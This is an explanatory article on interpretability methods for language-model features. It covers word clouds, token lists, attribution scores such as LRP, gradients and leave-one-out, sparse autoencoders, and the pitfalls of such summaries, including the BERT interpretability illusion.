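# Word clouds and other aggregated summaries of what a language model's features respond to

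## What a word cloud of a model feature is

A word cloud of a model feature shows the words or short phrases that most strongly activate one internal unit of a neural network that processes text. The unit has no label and is just a number that rises on some inputs and stays low on others. To learn what makes it rise, researchers run many texts through the network and score the words in them. They then summarize the scores as a word cloud, a ranked list, a few example texts or a one-sentence description. In a word cloud, words with higher scores appear in larger type.

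*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) includes one such cloud for a feature of a small text classifier. It consists of two-word phrases from the training texts, such as "love love", "love my" and "loves his", each sized by the value the feature took on it. A reader will be tempted to conclude that the feature detects affection or praise, and that the classifier counts it as a sign of a positive review.

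The cloud gives some support to the idea that the feature responds to praise. But two of those three phrases end in a possessive, and a feature for talk about one's own belongings and relatives might produce much the same cloud. The cloud also gives no evidence of how the classifier uses the feature, because it does not show the weights that connect the feature to the classes. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues do not name this classifier's task, but they point out that if it sorts texts by sentiment and the weights tie the feature to the negative class, the model has a fault. They add that if it sorts products into categories, the phrases are no help, since they fit every category equally well. In a restaurant review classifier from the same work, some people took one cloud to be positive, although the feature's weights were 0.209 for the positive class and 0.385 for the negative.

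### Tokens, activations and features

A network receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers, and computes further numbers from these vectors in layers. A neuron is a unit that computes one of these further numbers, and its activation is the value it computes for a given token or text.

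The classifier behind "love my" is a convolutional network, which slides short windows over the text, and its arithmetic is simple enough to write out. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, do so as follows. Let $u_i$ be the vectors of a few consecutive words starting at position $i$, joined end to end, and let the filter $f_j$ be a list of learned weights of the same length. Then

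$$F_{ij} = \langle u_i, f_j \rangle, \qquad p_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\max_i F_{ij}\right).$$

$F_{ij}$ is the filter's score for the phrase at position $i$, calculated by multiplying the phrase and the filter entry by entry and adding up the products. The activation for the whole text, $p_j$, is the highest of these scores, or zero if all are negative. A last layer multiplies the activations of all the filters by class weights and turns the results into probabilities. Because only the highest score is kept, a filter two words wide takes its value from a single pair of words in each text, and the "love my" cloud is a collection of these highest-scoring pairs.

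Because $F_{ij}$ is a sum, it splits exactly into the contributions of single words. For one filter in a model that Jacovi and colleagues trained on electronics reviews, the highest-scoring phrase was "poorly designed junk", at 7.31. "Poorly" contributed 5.47, "designed" 0.97 and "junk" 0.87. These shares are attributions (also called "salience" or "relevance"), which are scores for how much each input token contributed to a feature's activation or to a model's output. Scores in deeper networks don't split this simply, so researchers need special methods to work out the shares. A breakdown of one input, like that of "poorly designed junk", is a local explanation, while a word cloud is a global explanation because it describes the feature's behaviour over many inputs.

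Single neurons often make poor subjects for a summary. Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied networks that take in a text word by word and update a running memory. They found that a single word generally changed almost every unit, and that one unit could respond strongly to a whole set of words. One remedy is to look for directions instead, weighted combinations of many neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns such combinations. In the formulation that *Position* (2025) sets out, an encoder turns a vector $x$ into a code $z$, and training penalises both errors in rebuilding $x$ and large codes. With $x$ as the model's activations and $\hat{x}$ as the copy rebuilt from $z$, the loss is

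$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The code may have more entries than $x$, but the penalty with weight $\lambda$ pushes most of them to zero on any one input. Each entry is a feature, and researchers hope each will respond to one recognisable pattern.

"Feature" also has an older sense, which causes confusion. In machine learning, any input variable can be called a feature, so the features of a classifier that works on word counts are words. Horn, Arras and colleagues (2017) use the term this way in *Exploring text datasets by visualizing relevant words*. Their classifier picks the class $c$ with the highest $b_c + w_c^\top x$, where $x$ has an entry for every word in the vocabulary. The classifiers of Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues end in almost the same formula, $\mathrm{softmax}(Wf + b)$, but there the features are the entries of $f$, which the network itself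 computes (30 of them in their experiments). Here a feature is always an internal unit: a neuron, a direction or an SAE entry.

### Three clouds that look alike

Horn and colleagues took 10,000 paragraphs from papers on ten types of cancer and drew word clouds of the lung cancer paragraphs in several ways, which makes the differences between the clouds easy to see.

The simplest kind of word cloud shows word frequencies. Raw counts would fill it with "and" and "the", so the usual measure is tf-idf, which multiplies a word's normalised count in a document by $\log(N/n)$, where $N$ is the number of documents and $n$ is the number that contain the word. Horn and colleagues summed each word's tf-idf values over all the lung cancer paragraphs. "Patients" came out large because some paragraphs use it often and enough others never do, even though the word doesn't help distinguish lung cancer from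 other cancers.

A cloud of the words that matter to a predicted class needs a trained model. Horn and colleagues trained a support vector machine (SVM), here a linear classifier with a weight for every word in every class, and scored word $i$ for class $c$ as

$$r_c(i) = \sum_{k \in c} \left( w_{ci}\, x_{ki} + \frac{b_c}{T} \right),$$

where $x_{ki}$ is the word's tf-idf value in document $k$ and $T$ the size of the vocabulary. A word now needs both frequency and weight. Scores can also be negative, as with "breast cancer", which counted against the lung cancer class. The correction was only partial: "patients" still ranked fairly high, a small positive weight times a large frequency. When they trained the classifier to recognise the type of section instead, the clouds filled with references to tables and figures for results sections and with phrases such as "our study" for discussions.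 The collection was the same; the classifier had a different task.

A word cloud for one internal feature doesn't show how the rest of the network uses that feature. A word can matter a great deal for predicting a class but barely activate the feature, because other features respond to it. A word can also activate a feature that has little effect on the output. Jacovi and colleagues found such a filter in a model of film reviews and could discard 99.99 per cent of its activations without hurting the model's performance. A word cloud of that filter's top phrases might well have been readable anyway.

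Replacing the classifier leaves the frequency cloud unchanged but changes the class cloud. The feature cloud may no longer have a unit to describe, because the new network might not contain a matching one.

Another similar-looking kind of word cloud takes its words from written summaries of features. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) shows such clouds for the SAE features of whole layers of a model. At layer 10, the clouds include "airport" and "stadium" for visual features and "competitive" and "intensity" for language features. These words may not have occurred in any input that activated a feature, and any error in the summaries carries over into the clouds.

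### From counting words to scoring units

Word clouds began as summaries of texts, and most of the tools that Horn and colleagues knew of in 2017 sized words by term frequency. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016) had already applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method from image classification, to text for the first time. LRP measures a different quantity, each input's share of the network's output score. It passes the score back through the layers, and the shares add up to the score. The paper displayed the shares as coloured highlights on single documents, so its explanations were local.

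A few months later, *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016) pooled LRP scores over 7,532 test posts from twenty internet newsgroups and listed the thirty highest-scoring words for a class. For the group on space, a convolutional network put "spacecraft" and "orbit" at the top. An SVM with practically the same accuracy, 80.10 per cent against 80.19, ranked the names "pat", "henry" and "nicho" highly. In the training posts, 79.1 per cent of the 201 occurrences of "henry" were in the space group. Counting words would have revealed that pattern, but not that the SVM relied on the name while the network seemed much less affected. This is the main argument for using relevance scores rather than word frequencies to learn about a model.

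Horn and colleagues made word clouds from such scores, using a linear SVM instead of a deep network because it trains in minutes. For exploring an unfamiliar collection, though, they came to prefer a score that needs no classifier and works even for groups too small to train one on. It compares the share of a class's documents that contain the word with a baseline, which is the mean of that share in the other classes plus one standard deviation. The score is the average of two numbers: the difference between share and baseline, set to zero if negative, and a rescaled ratio of share to baseline, which reaches its maximum of 1 when the share is four times the baseline. With a baseline of 0.05, a word in 30 per cent of the documents scores 0.625 and a word in all of them scores 0.975. They still recommended LRP for understanding a classifier's decisions.

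Clouds for internal units appeared in the same year. Ming and colleagues measured how much each unit changed in response to a word, averaged this over all the word's occurrences, and grouped strongly linked words and units. The words in each group formed a cloud representing that group's units, and one cloud consisted roughly of prepositions. Jacovi and colleagues listed phrases for individual filters. In 2020, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues gave each hidden feature its own cloud so that people could find bad features and switch them off. They made the clouds by starting LRP from the feature instead of from the output.

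They also saw that the method would be hard to scale, because somebody has to look at every cloud and BERT-base, a widely used language model of the time, has 768 features before its final layer. SAE dictionaries can be even larger, and their features are usually summarized more simply. Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, observe that existing analyses rely almost exclusively on lists of top tokens or on the SAE's decoder weights. The lists vary a good deal in quality. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025), one feature has the list "py", "Python", "Python", "python", "python", which is clear enough. Another has "cida", "raps", "dig", "kenn", "AEC", which is hard to interpret without the surrounding text. Example pages, like those in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse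 Autoencoders* (2026), supply some of that text.

### The steps, and what they discard

Clouds, lists and example pages come out of much the same sequence of operations, though not every project carries out all of them.

1. Score the tokens or phrases of each text by how much they contributed to the feature's activation.
2. Choose the texts, and the range of activations to include. The "love my" cloud draws on training texts only.
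3. Combine a word's scores from many texts into one number. The rule for this is the aggregation function, and it matters: "she" entered the SVM's list for the medical newsgroup on the strength of one post that used it 18 times.
4. Separate the patterns, if the feature is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated ones.
5. Draw the result.
6. Test it, for instance by predicting which new texts will activate the feature.
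7. Act on it, for instance by ablation, which means switching the feature off.

A person can read a word cloud in seconds because the steps before the drawing discard the context of each word, the order of the words and the variation between texts. Ming and colleagues averaged a unit's responses over a word's occurrences because the response depends on the words before it. The average is steadier but no longer shows that dependence. Horn and colleagues kept a little of the word order by joining frequent word pairs before scoring, so that "Memphis Grizzlies", a basketball team, would not look like a reference to bears.

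A word cloud can leave out the context needed to understand a feature. In a model of Yelp reviews studied by Jacovi and colleagues, one filter that supports the positive class responds to "am so grateful" and "also well worth", but also to "go wrong when". In the reviews, "go wrong" overwhelmingly follows a negation, as in "can't go wrong". The negation falls just outside the filter's three-word window, so in a cloud the phrase looks like a mistake. Of the phrases that passed the filter's threshold, 83 per cent belonged to a family of intensified praise and 17 per cent to a family beginning with words like "go wrong". A single cloud would mix the two families.

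A cloud of high scorers cannot show everything a feature responds to. In the electronics model, one filter gives "is extremely useful" a score of 9.5 and "is not useful" a score of 2.86, because "not" contributes −3.4. The absence of "not" is part of the filter's pattern, but a cloud can only show words that are present.

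## Scoring how much each token matters to a feature

A filter in a convolutional network covers only a few words, so it is easy to find the words that activate it. This is harder in transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer feature has a value at every token, and that value can depend on anything earlier in the text, because a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Anyone making a word cloud for such a feature has to choose which tokens to show: those at which the feature is active, the earlier ones that caused the activation, or those that the feature makes the model more likely to produce next.

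### Where a feature is active, what caused it and what it predicts

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* includes a case study of how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed sentences like "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activated first, then features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

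Suppose one late feature does the last step by raising the probability of "Austin". It has to be active at "is", because a transformer predicts the next token from the last position in the text. "Dallas" and "capital" caused the activation, and "Austin" doesn't occur in the sentence. A word cloud of this feature could therefore consist of "is" and other small words that come before a city's name, or of "capital" and the names of Texan towns, or of "Austin" alone. The cloud of small words would be nearly useless, but it is the easiest to make because it needs only the activations.

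*Circuit Insights* (2025) gives another example, a neuron whose most important input tokens are "on" and "pada", an Indonesian word for "on". The neuron promotes "behalf" and suppresses "on" and "in". From the inputs alone, it appears to detect prepositions. Given that it promotes "behalf", a better guess is that it helps complete "on behalf of".

Automatic labelling can go wrong here. To label SAE features, *FADE* (2025) prompts a language model to describe the active tokens and ignore the rest of the sentence unless absolutely necessary. For the "Austin" feature, that would produce a description of "is". Many features are simpler, though. The experiments in *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) link SAE features to short token sequences ending at the current token, closely enough to predict which input tokens will activate a given feature. If a feature responds to the current token, it is active on the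 same token that causes its activation, so a plain list of active tokens is fine.

*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) gives a clear example, from images, of a feature that was most active away from what caused it to activate. The feature, labeled "Despair", was most active on a patch of background floor. When the researchers traced the activation back to the image, they found that spilled pills elsewhere in the picture had caused it.

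The best set of tokens depends on what the summary is for. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) compares descriptions written from strongly activating texts with descriptions written from promoted tokens. The descriptions from activating texts were typically better at matching the inputs that activate a feature, but generally worse at capturing its effect on what the model writes. Promoted tokens are therefore the better choice for steering a model's output. Learning what a feature detects requires finding the tokens that cause it to activate, which takes an attribution method.

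### Passing an activation back to the words

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method behind the clouds of Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, works on one neuron at a time. Suppose that neuron $k$ computes its value from $n$ neurons in the layer below:

$$x_k = g\left(\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j w_{jk} + b_k\right).$$

The weights $w_{jk}$ and the bias $b_k$ are learned numbers, and $g$ is a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. If the $n$ neurons share the bias equally, neuron $j$ contributes

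$$z_{jk} = x_j w_{jk} + \frac{b_k}{n}.$$

LRP takes the relevance $R_k$ of neuron $k$ and divides it among the neurons below in proportion to these contributions:

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{z_{jk}}{\epsilon + \sum_{j'} z_{j'k}}\, R_k, \qquad R_j = \sum_k R_{j \leftarrow k}.$$

The small positive number $\epsilon$ limits the scores when the contributions nearly cancel. The second formula is needed because one neuron can feed several neurons above it. The same division is repeated layer by layer until the relevance reaches the word vectors. A word's score is the sum of the relevance over all the entries of its vector.

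For a feature cloud, the relevance starts as the feature's own activation and passes only through the layers below the feature, so the weights the classifier gives the feature don't affect the scores.

As an example, take a feature without a bias that covers the two words "not good". "Not" contributes −1.0 and "good" contributes 1.8. The sum is 0.8, ReLU leaves it unchanged, and the relevance starts at 0.8. With a negligible $\epsilon$,

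$$R_{\text{not}} = \frac{-1.0}{0.8} \times 0.8 = -1.0, \qquad R_{\text{good}} = \frac{1.8}{0.8} \times 0.8 = 1.8.$$

The two scores, 1.8 for "good" and −1.0 for "not", add up to the activation of 0.8. A cloud that draws only positive scores shows "good" at 1.8 and leaves out "not". A text with "good" but no "not" would add the same 1.8 to the cloud, even though the feature's activation there would be 1.8 instead of 0.8. The cloud therefore doesn't show that negation cuts the activation by more than half.

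For a feature with ReLU, a second cloud for negative scores would show words such as "not" only from texts where they weakened the feature without turning it off completely. If "not" contributed −2.0, the sum would be −0.2, and ReLU would turn it into zero. There would then be no relevance to distribute among the tokens, so "not" would score zero even though it had turned the feature off.

The stabiliser changes the scores a little. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ they become −0.89 and 1.6, which add up to 0.71, so part of the activation is lost. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues used $10^{-7}$, which loses almost nothing but gives little protection when contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron in a middle layer has contributions of −1.00 and 1.01 and a relevance of 0.5 from the layer above, the scores are −50 and 50.5 without a stabiliser, and about −4.5 and 4.6 with $\epsilon = 0.1$. The formula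 also has a flaw, since adding a positive $\epsilon$ to a slightly negative sum moves the denominator closer to zero. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by multiplying $\epsilon$ by the sign of the sum.

### How FIND turned the scores into clouds

For convolutional networks, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues could draw each filter's highest-scoring phrases directly, as in the "love my" cloud. Max-pooling keeps only a filter's highest score in each text, so all the relevance goes to the phrase with that score. Running LRP and extracting the neighbouring words with non-zero scores would give the same result.

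The shortcut has an advantage for negation. "Not good" would enter the cloud as a whole phrase at 0.8, so the reader would see both words. It would also be smaller than a phrase in which both words raise the activation. But the cloud doesn't show each word's contribution, so the reader couldn't tell from "not good" alone that one word counteracts the other.

They also tried a bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads a text in both directions and keeps a running memory. Any word in the text can affect one of its features, so there is no short window to cut out. Instead, they took the three words with the highest positive relevance from each training text and put them in one cloud, and put the three most negative in another. In the example above, "good" would go in the positive cloud and "not" in the negative one, and nothing would show that the words had been next to each other. Later experiments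 with people led Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues to suspect that these paired clouds might not describe the features accurately.

### Gradients and other scores

A gradient is the rate at which a value changes when its inputs change slightly. Let $f$ be the feature's activation and $x_i$ the vector of word $i$. The gradient norm $\lVert \nabla_{x_i} f \rVert_2$ measures how sensitive the activation is to small changes in that vector. It is never negative, so it can't separate words that raise the activation from words that lower it. Gradient × input, the dot product $\nabla_{x_i} f \cdot x_i$, can be positive or negative.

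A gradient can be close to zero even for an important word, if the network has reached a point where a little more of that word makes no difference. Integrated gradients address this by moving from a baseline text $b$, which stands for missing information, to the real text $x$ in $m$ steps and averaging the gradients on the way:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_i} f\left(b + \frac{k}{m}(x - b)\right) \cdot (x_i - b_i).$$

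The most direct score is leave-one-out, which is the feature's activation with the word present minus its activation with the word removed. The table gives all of these scores for "not good", using zeros both as the baseline and in place of a removed word.

| Method | "not" | "good" | Computation per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | length of the filter's weights for the first word | length of the filter's weights for the second word | one backward pass |
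| Gradient × input | −1.0 | 1.8 | one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | −1.0 | 1.8 | one backward pass per step |
| LRP | −1.0 | 1.8 | one backward pass |
| Leave-one-out | −1.0 | 0.8 | one extra forward pass per word |

In a network this small, the gradient norm doesn't depend on the words, so any other pair of words that activated the filter would get the same two scores. Leave-one-out gives "good" only 0.8, because the activation can't fall below zero when "good" is removed. The three signed methods that use a backward pass agree here, but their scores differ in deeper networks. The methods are still closely related. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) gives a version of LRP as the input multiplied by a gradient, with changes to how the gradient passes through certain layers.

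### A test with planted shortcuts

When methods disagree, it is hard to know which one is right, because nobody knows which tokens really matter to the model. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) reports a large disagreement over one film review, in which the token "eastwood" was the most important by gradient norm, the least important by gradient × input, and somewhere in the middle by integrated gradients.

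They planted the important tokens themselves by copying examples from real classification datasets, inserting made-up tokens such as "#0" and "#1", and setting each copy's label according to the inserted tokens. In the simplest version of this shortcut, one token decided the label. In another, that token counted only if a second one was also present, and in a third the order of two tokens mattered. They then trained models on a mixture of real and altered examples. These models reached at least 99.7 per cent accuracy on test texts that all contained the shortcut, while models trained without the altered examples got 50 per cent. The first group must therefore have relied on the planted tokens, so a good attribution method should rank those tokens at the top.

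For BERT, the gradient norm almost always ranked the planted tokens highest. Its precision, the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted, was at least 0.99 in seven of nine settings and never below 0.87. Gradient × input had a precision between 0.29 and 0.59. Integrated gradients depended heavily on the baseline, and even the best version did much worse than the gradient norm. For an LSTM, the order was often reversed. Gradient × input found every single-token shortcut, but its precision dropped to 0.35 in one of the two-token settings. The gradient norm's precision was around 0.5 in most settings.

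Small choices mattered as much as the method. Averaging the entries of BERT's gradient vector instead of taking the vector's length reduced precision from near 1 to between 0.34 and 0.46. Positive and negative entries probably cancel in the average.

This is more useful as history than as a recommendation for feature clouds. Bastings and colleagues didn't test LRP, and they scored tokens against the predicted class rather than a hidden feature. Their best-performing method would also hide the problem with "not good" by drawing both words as if they supported the feature.

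### Attribution in transformers since then

Researchers have had to write new LRP rules for transformers. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early implementations applied the rules only in attention layers and left out the other main type of layer. Two results labelled "LRP" may therefore come from different calculations.

Attention is the hard part because it multiplies attention weights, which determine how much information comes from each earlier token, by value vectors, which hold the information. Both depend on the input, so it isn't obvious how to divide the credit between them. The AttnLRP rules give half to each, while the CP-LRP rules treat the attention weights as fixed and send all the relevance through the value vectors.

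You et al. found that equal splitting can give different scores for the same function, depending on the order of multiplication. Suppose the output is $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the first split gives 12 to the 4 and 12 to the pair, and the pair's share is then split into 6 and 6. If the network multiplies 3 by 4 first, the 2 gets 12 and the other numbers get 6 each. Leave-one-out gives each number 24 in both cases, because replacing any of them with zero removes the whole output. When You et al. trained a small attention network and calculated its products in two equivalent orders, the two sets of AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79.

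Using BERT and two sets of film reviews, You and colleagues then compared attribution methods with leave-one-out. On the shorter texts, CP-LRP had an average correlation of 0.52 with leave-one-out, against 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for integrated gradients. On the longer texts, CP-LRP was barely ahead of AttnLRP, at 0.26 against 0.25, and integrated gradients had 0.00. They attribute much of AttnLRP's error to its rule for softmax, the function that turns raw attention scores into weights, especially in the middle and later layers. Even a correlation of 0.52 means that the scores often differ from the effect of removing a word.

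Leave-one-out is also open to question. You et al. acknowledge that hiding a token may give the model a type of input it isn't used to. In another test, they removed tokens in order of importance and in the reverse order, and measured how differently the prediction changed. On the shorter texts, AttnLRP scored 0.83, slightly ahead of CP-LRP at 0.79 and leave-one-out at 0.78.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that a faithful attribution's scores should predict what happens when somebody changes the input, and that those changes should be of a kind the model saw in training. According to the paper, gradient methods fail the first condition because they measure sensitivity to tiny changes, while people make large ones. Methods that mask words fail the second unless training included masked texts. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with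 Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that when such tests are used to compare methods, a method's result can improve just because more of the text survives the masking. It proposes adjusting the attribution scores so that every method keeps the same expected amount of information.

When a model generates text, some of the causes of an activation may be words that the model itself wrote earlier. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence through these generated tokens back to the original prompt. On two question datasets with Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, this method did better in all 40 comparisons, by 11 per cent on average. A word cloud of what causes a feature to activate late in a long answer should probably use a similar method, or it may list only the model's own intermediate words.

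Researchers have also started attribution from SAE features. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* passed relevance from one SAE feature through the SAE's encoder and then down through the transformer, which is how it found the spilled pills. AttnLRP did better in that paper than integrated gradients and plain gradients. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026) describes a similar way to trace important SAE features back to a language model's input tokens.

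These results don't show that one method is best for every word cloud. CP-LRP has the best support as a substitute for leave-one-out that needs less compute, but that evidence comes from a single older model's predictions, not from hidden features. A sensible precaution is to use a signed score, then remove the highest-scoring words from a sample of texts and check whether the feature's activation drops. Leave-one-out takes a lot of compute for a whole corpus but is practical for a few hundred short texts.

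### Token lists without any texts

It is also possible to get a token list from a feature's weights alone, without running any text through the model. An SAE feature has an encoder direction $e_i$, which determines what activates it, and a decoder direction $d_i$, which is what it adds to the reconstruction. A language model has an embedding $w_v$ for each token $v$ that comes in and an unembedding $u_v$ for each token that it might predict. In the simplest form, the scores are

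$$\text{input score} = \langle w_v, e_i \rangle, \qquad \text{output score} = \langle u_v, d_i \rangle.$$

The tokens with the highest input scores should tend to activate the feature, and those with the highest output scores are the ones it promotes most directly. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses both lists as a counterpart to collecting activating prompts. The lists take little compute, since one matrix multiplication scores the whole vocabulary, and they don't depend on the choice of corpus. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* reports that output-based methods helped find activating inputs for "dead" features, for which none were known.

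The lists leave out context. The input score treats each token as if it had just entered the network, but a feature in a middle layer works on vectors that attention has already changed. The feature behind "Austin" might have no informative input list, because "is" activates it only after "Dallas" and "capital", and the list can't show that combination. Some features also act mainly on attention, by changing which positions a token draws information from or how strongly later tokens draw on it. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* notes that such a feature can have a precise function without matching a recognisable token on either the input or the output side.

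Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VASAE*, build the token names into the training of the SAE. For each feature they find the token embedding that points in the most similar direction to the decoder direction, and the SAE gets a reward for bringing the two closer together:

$$s_i = \max_v \cos(d_i, w_v), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} - \lambda\, \frac{1}{D} \sum_{i=1}^{D} s_i.$$

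Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}}$ is the usual error in rebuilding the activations, $D$ is the number of features and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the reward. The nearest token becomes the feature's name. In every layer of GPT-2 small except the last, 89 to 94 per cent of the features had a similarity above 0.8. In the last layer, 68.5 per cent did. Most features of an ordinary SAE had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. The new SAE rebuilt the activations as well as the ordinary one, but forcing every decoder direction to equal a token embedding ruined the reconstruction.

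The training rewarded similarity between features and token embeddings, so the high percentages show only that features can move close to those embeddings without hurting reconstruction. A feature named "Street" may still not respond to streets. Zhang and colleagues looked at individual sentences, and in one about a café on Baker Street, GPT-2 small's features had names such as "located", "Street" and "corner". In Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model, 92.8 per cent of the first layer's features were close to a token, but the names were less consistent in the middle layer they tested and unstable in the final one.

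It isn't clear which of the three sets a name belongs to. GPT-2 small uses the same vectors for embedding and unembedding, so the nearest token is roughly one that the feature promotes. Llama-3.1-8B uses different vectors, so the name may be neither a token that activates the feature nor one that the feature promotes. Many features also share a name, so a word cloud of names would make the dictionary look less varied than it is. Zhang and colleagues treat a name as a starting label, not as an explanation of the feature.

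### Features with no single token to show

Some properties belong to a whole response. An answer can be wrong, sarcastic or evasive without containing any word that means so. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, trained SAEs to find features of this kind. Instead of giving the SAE one token's activations at a time, they averaged the activations over a complete turn in a conversation:

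$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} x_t,$$

where $T$ is the set of tokens in the turn. Details that change from token to token mostly cancel in the average, while topic, tone and similar properties remain. An ordinary SAE can't simply take the average as its input. On averaged activations from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, its normalised reconstruction error was 0.355, against 0.097 for the SAE trained on averages.

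One test answer claimed that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, when the correct answer is 88. The turn-averaged SAE had an active feature for incorrect answers to this type of puzzle, and another for stating false mathematical facts with confidence. For comparison, Der and colleagues summed the activations of an ordinary SAE's features over all the tokens of the answer and kept the 128 features with the highest totals. These covered digits, place values and arithmetic, but none related to the answer being wrong.

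They chose this example by hand to illustrate the difference, so it doesn't show how often the difference occurs. They also tested 2,000 turns, using a language model as the judge. When the judge had to decide which list of features described a turn more completely, turn-averaged features won 87.9 per cent of their comparisons on average. Ordinary features, ranked by their highest activation on any token, did better when the judge had to pick the right text out of ten from the feature descriptions. They led to the right text 95.0 per cent of the time, compared with 73.9 per cent for turn-averaged features. Distinctive words help a lot in recognising a text but are less useful for describing its general character.

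Part of the gap in completeness may come from how the features were labelled. The language model that wrote the descriptions saw whole turns for the turn-averaged features, but for ordinary features it saw texts with the most active tokens marked, which encourages it to describe words.

A turn-averaged feature has one value for the whole turn, so there is no most active token to enlarge in a cloud. One could still divide the value among the tokens, because averaging and the encoder's first step are both linear. For the feature that responds to a wrong answer, this might give high scores to "95", "digit" and "highest". A cloud of those words would suggest a feature for numbers, but the answer is wrong only because of how the words fit together. A better summary would be several complete answers with the feature's value next to each, or a written description of what they have in common.

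## Choosing the texts and the range of activations

A word can appear in a cloud only if it occurs in the texts that were run through the model. Choosing texts for a small review classifier is easy because it will only ever process reviews. A general language model handles questions, novels, encyclopedia articles and computer code, and no corpus of manageable size covers all of them well. A summary therefore describes a feature on a particular corpus, and the same feature may appear to mean something else on another.

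### The BERT illusion

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 texts, mostly single sentences, through BERT without training it further. The texts came from four corpora: 164,246 questions from Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 items from a random part of Wikipedia, and 198,085 sentences from online novels. For each text, they took the 768 numbers that BERT's final layer computes for a marker at the start, and treated each position as a neuron. They then looked at the ten texts in a corpus with the highest value for a given neuron.

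In the Quora questions, the top texts for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In the question-answering passages, the top texts began with a date and reported an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of briefcases, pockets and coats. If each list were made into a word cloud, the first would probably feature "song" and "meaning", the second months and years, and the third "pulled" and "pocket". A reader who saw only one of these clouds would find it convincing.

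To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for a pattern in each set of ten texts. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether its texts were top-scoring or random. Some of the top-scoring sets belonged to neurons and others to random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of the 768 neurons.

| Source of the ten texts | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed | Texts fitting the pattern, on average |
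|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Random texts | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% | 5.05 |

The most worrying result is that the top texts for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of BERT's neurons, had a pattern as often as the top texts for individual neurons. There is no particular reason to expect BERT to use these mixtures, so a readable summary is poor evidence that a unit has a meaning.

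The annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. That average may come from only a few neurons. The neuron sets for the separate corpora add up to 25, so the 25 seem to be neuron-corpus pairs rather than 25 neurons that the annotators checked on all four corpora.

### Why the patterns change

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to differences between the corpora, to the way BERT groups similar texts, and to the annotators.

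A simple linear classifier could identify a text's corpus with high accuracy from BERT's vector alone, so each corpus occupies its own region of the vector space. The texts furthest along a given direction therefore differ from corpus to corpus. This explains why the patterns differ, but it doesn't explain why any patterns appear.

For that, they point to local similarity. BERT gives similar texts similar vectors, so a text with a very high value on some neuron tends to bring its neighbours with it. If one question about a song lyric is at the top for neuron 221, other questions about lyrics will probably be close behind, even if the neuron has nothing to do with songs. To test this, they measured the similarity between the top ten texts, and between each top text and its ten nearest neighbours in the full 768 dimensions. They made a histogram of each set of similarities, laid one over the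 other, and divided the area that the two share by the total area that they cover together. With $p_b$ and $q_b$ as the heights of the two histograms at bar $b$, the overlap is

$$L = \frac{\sum_b \min(p_b, q_b)}{\sum_b \max(p_b, q_b)}.$$

$L$ is 1 for identical histograms and 0 for histograms with no overlap. It averaged 0.026 for directions in which the annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 for the others. The difference is statistically clear, but both values are close to zero, so the result only modestly supports the claim that the patterns come mainly from local similarity.

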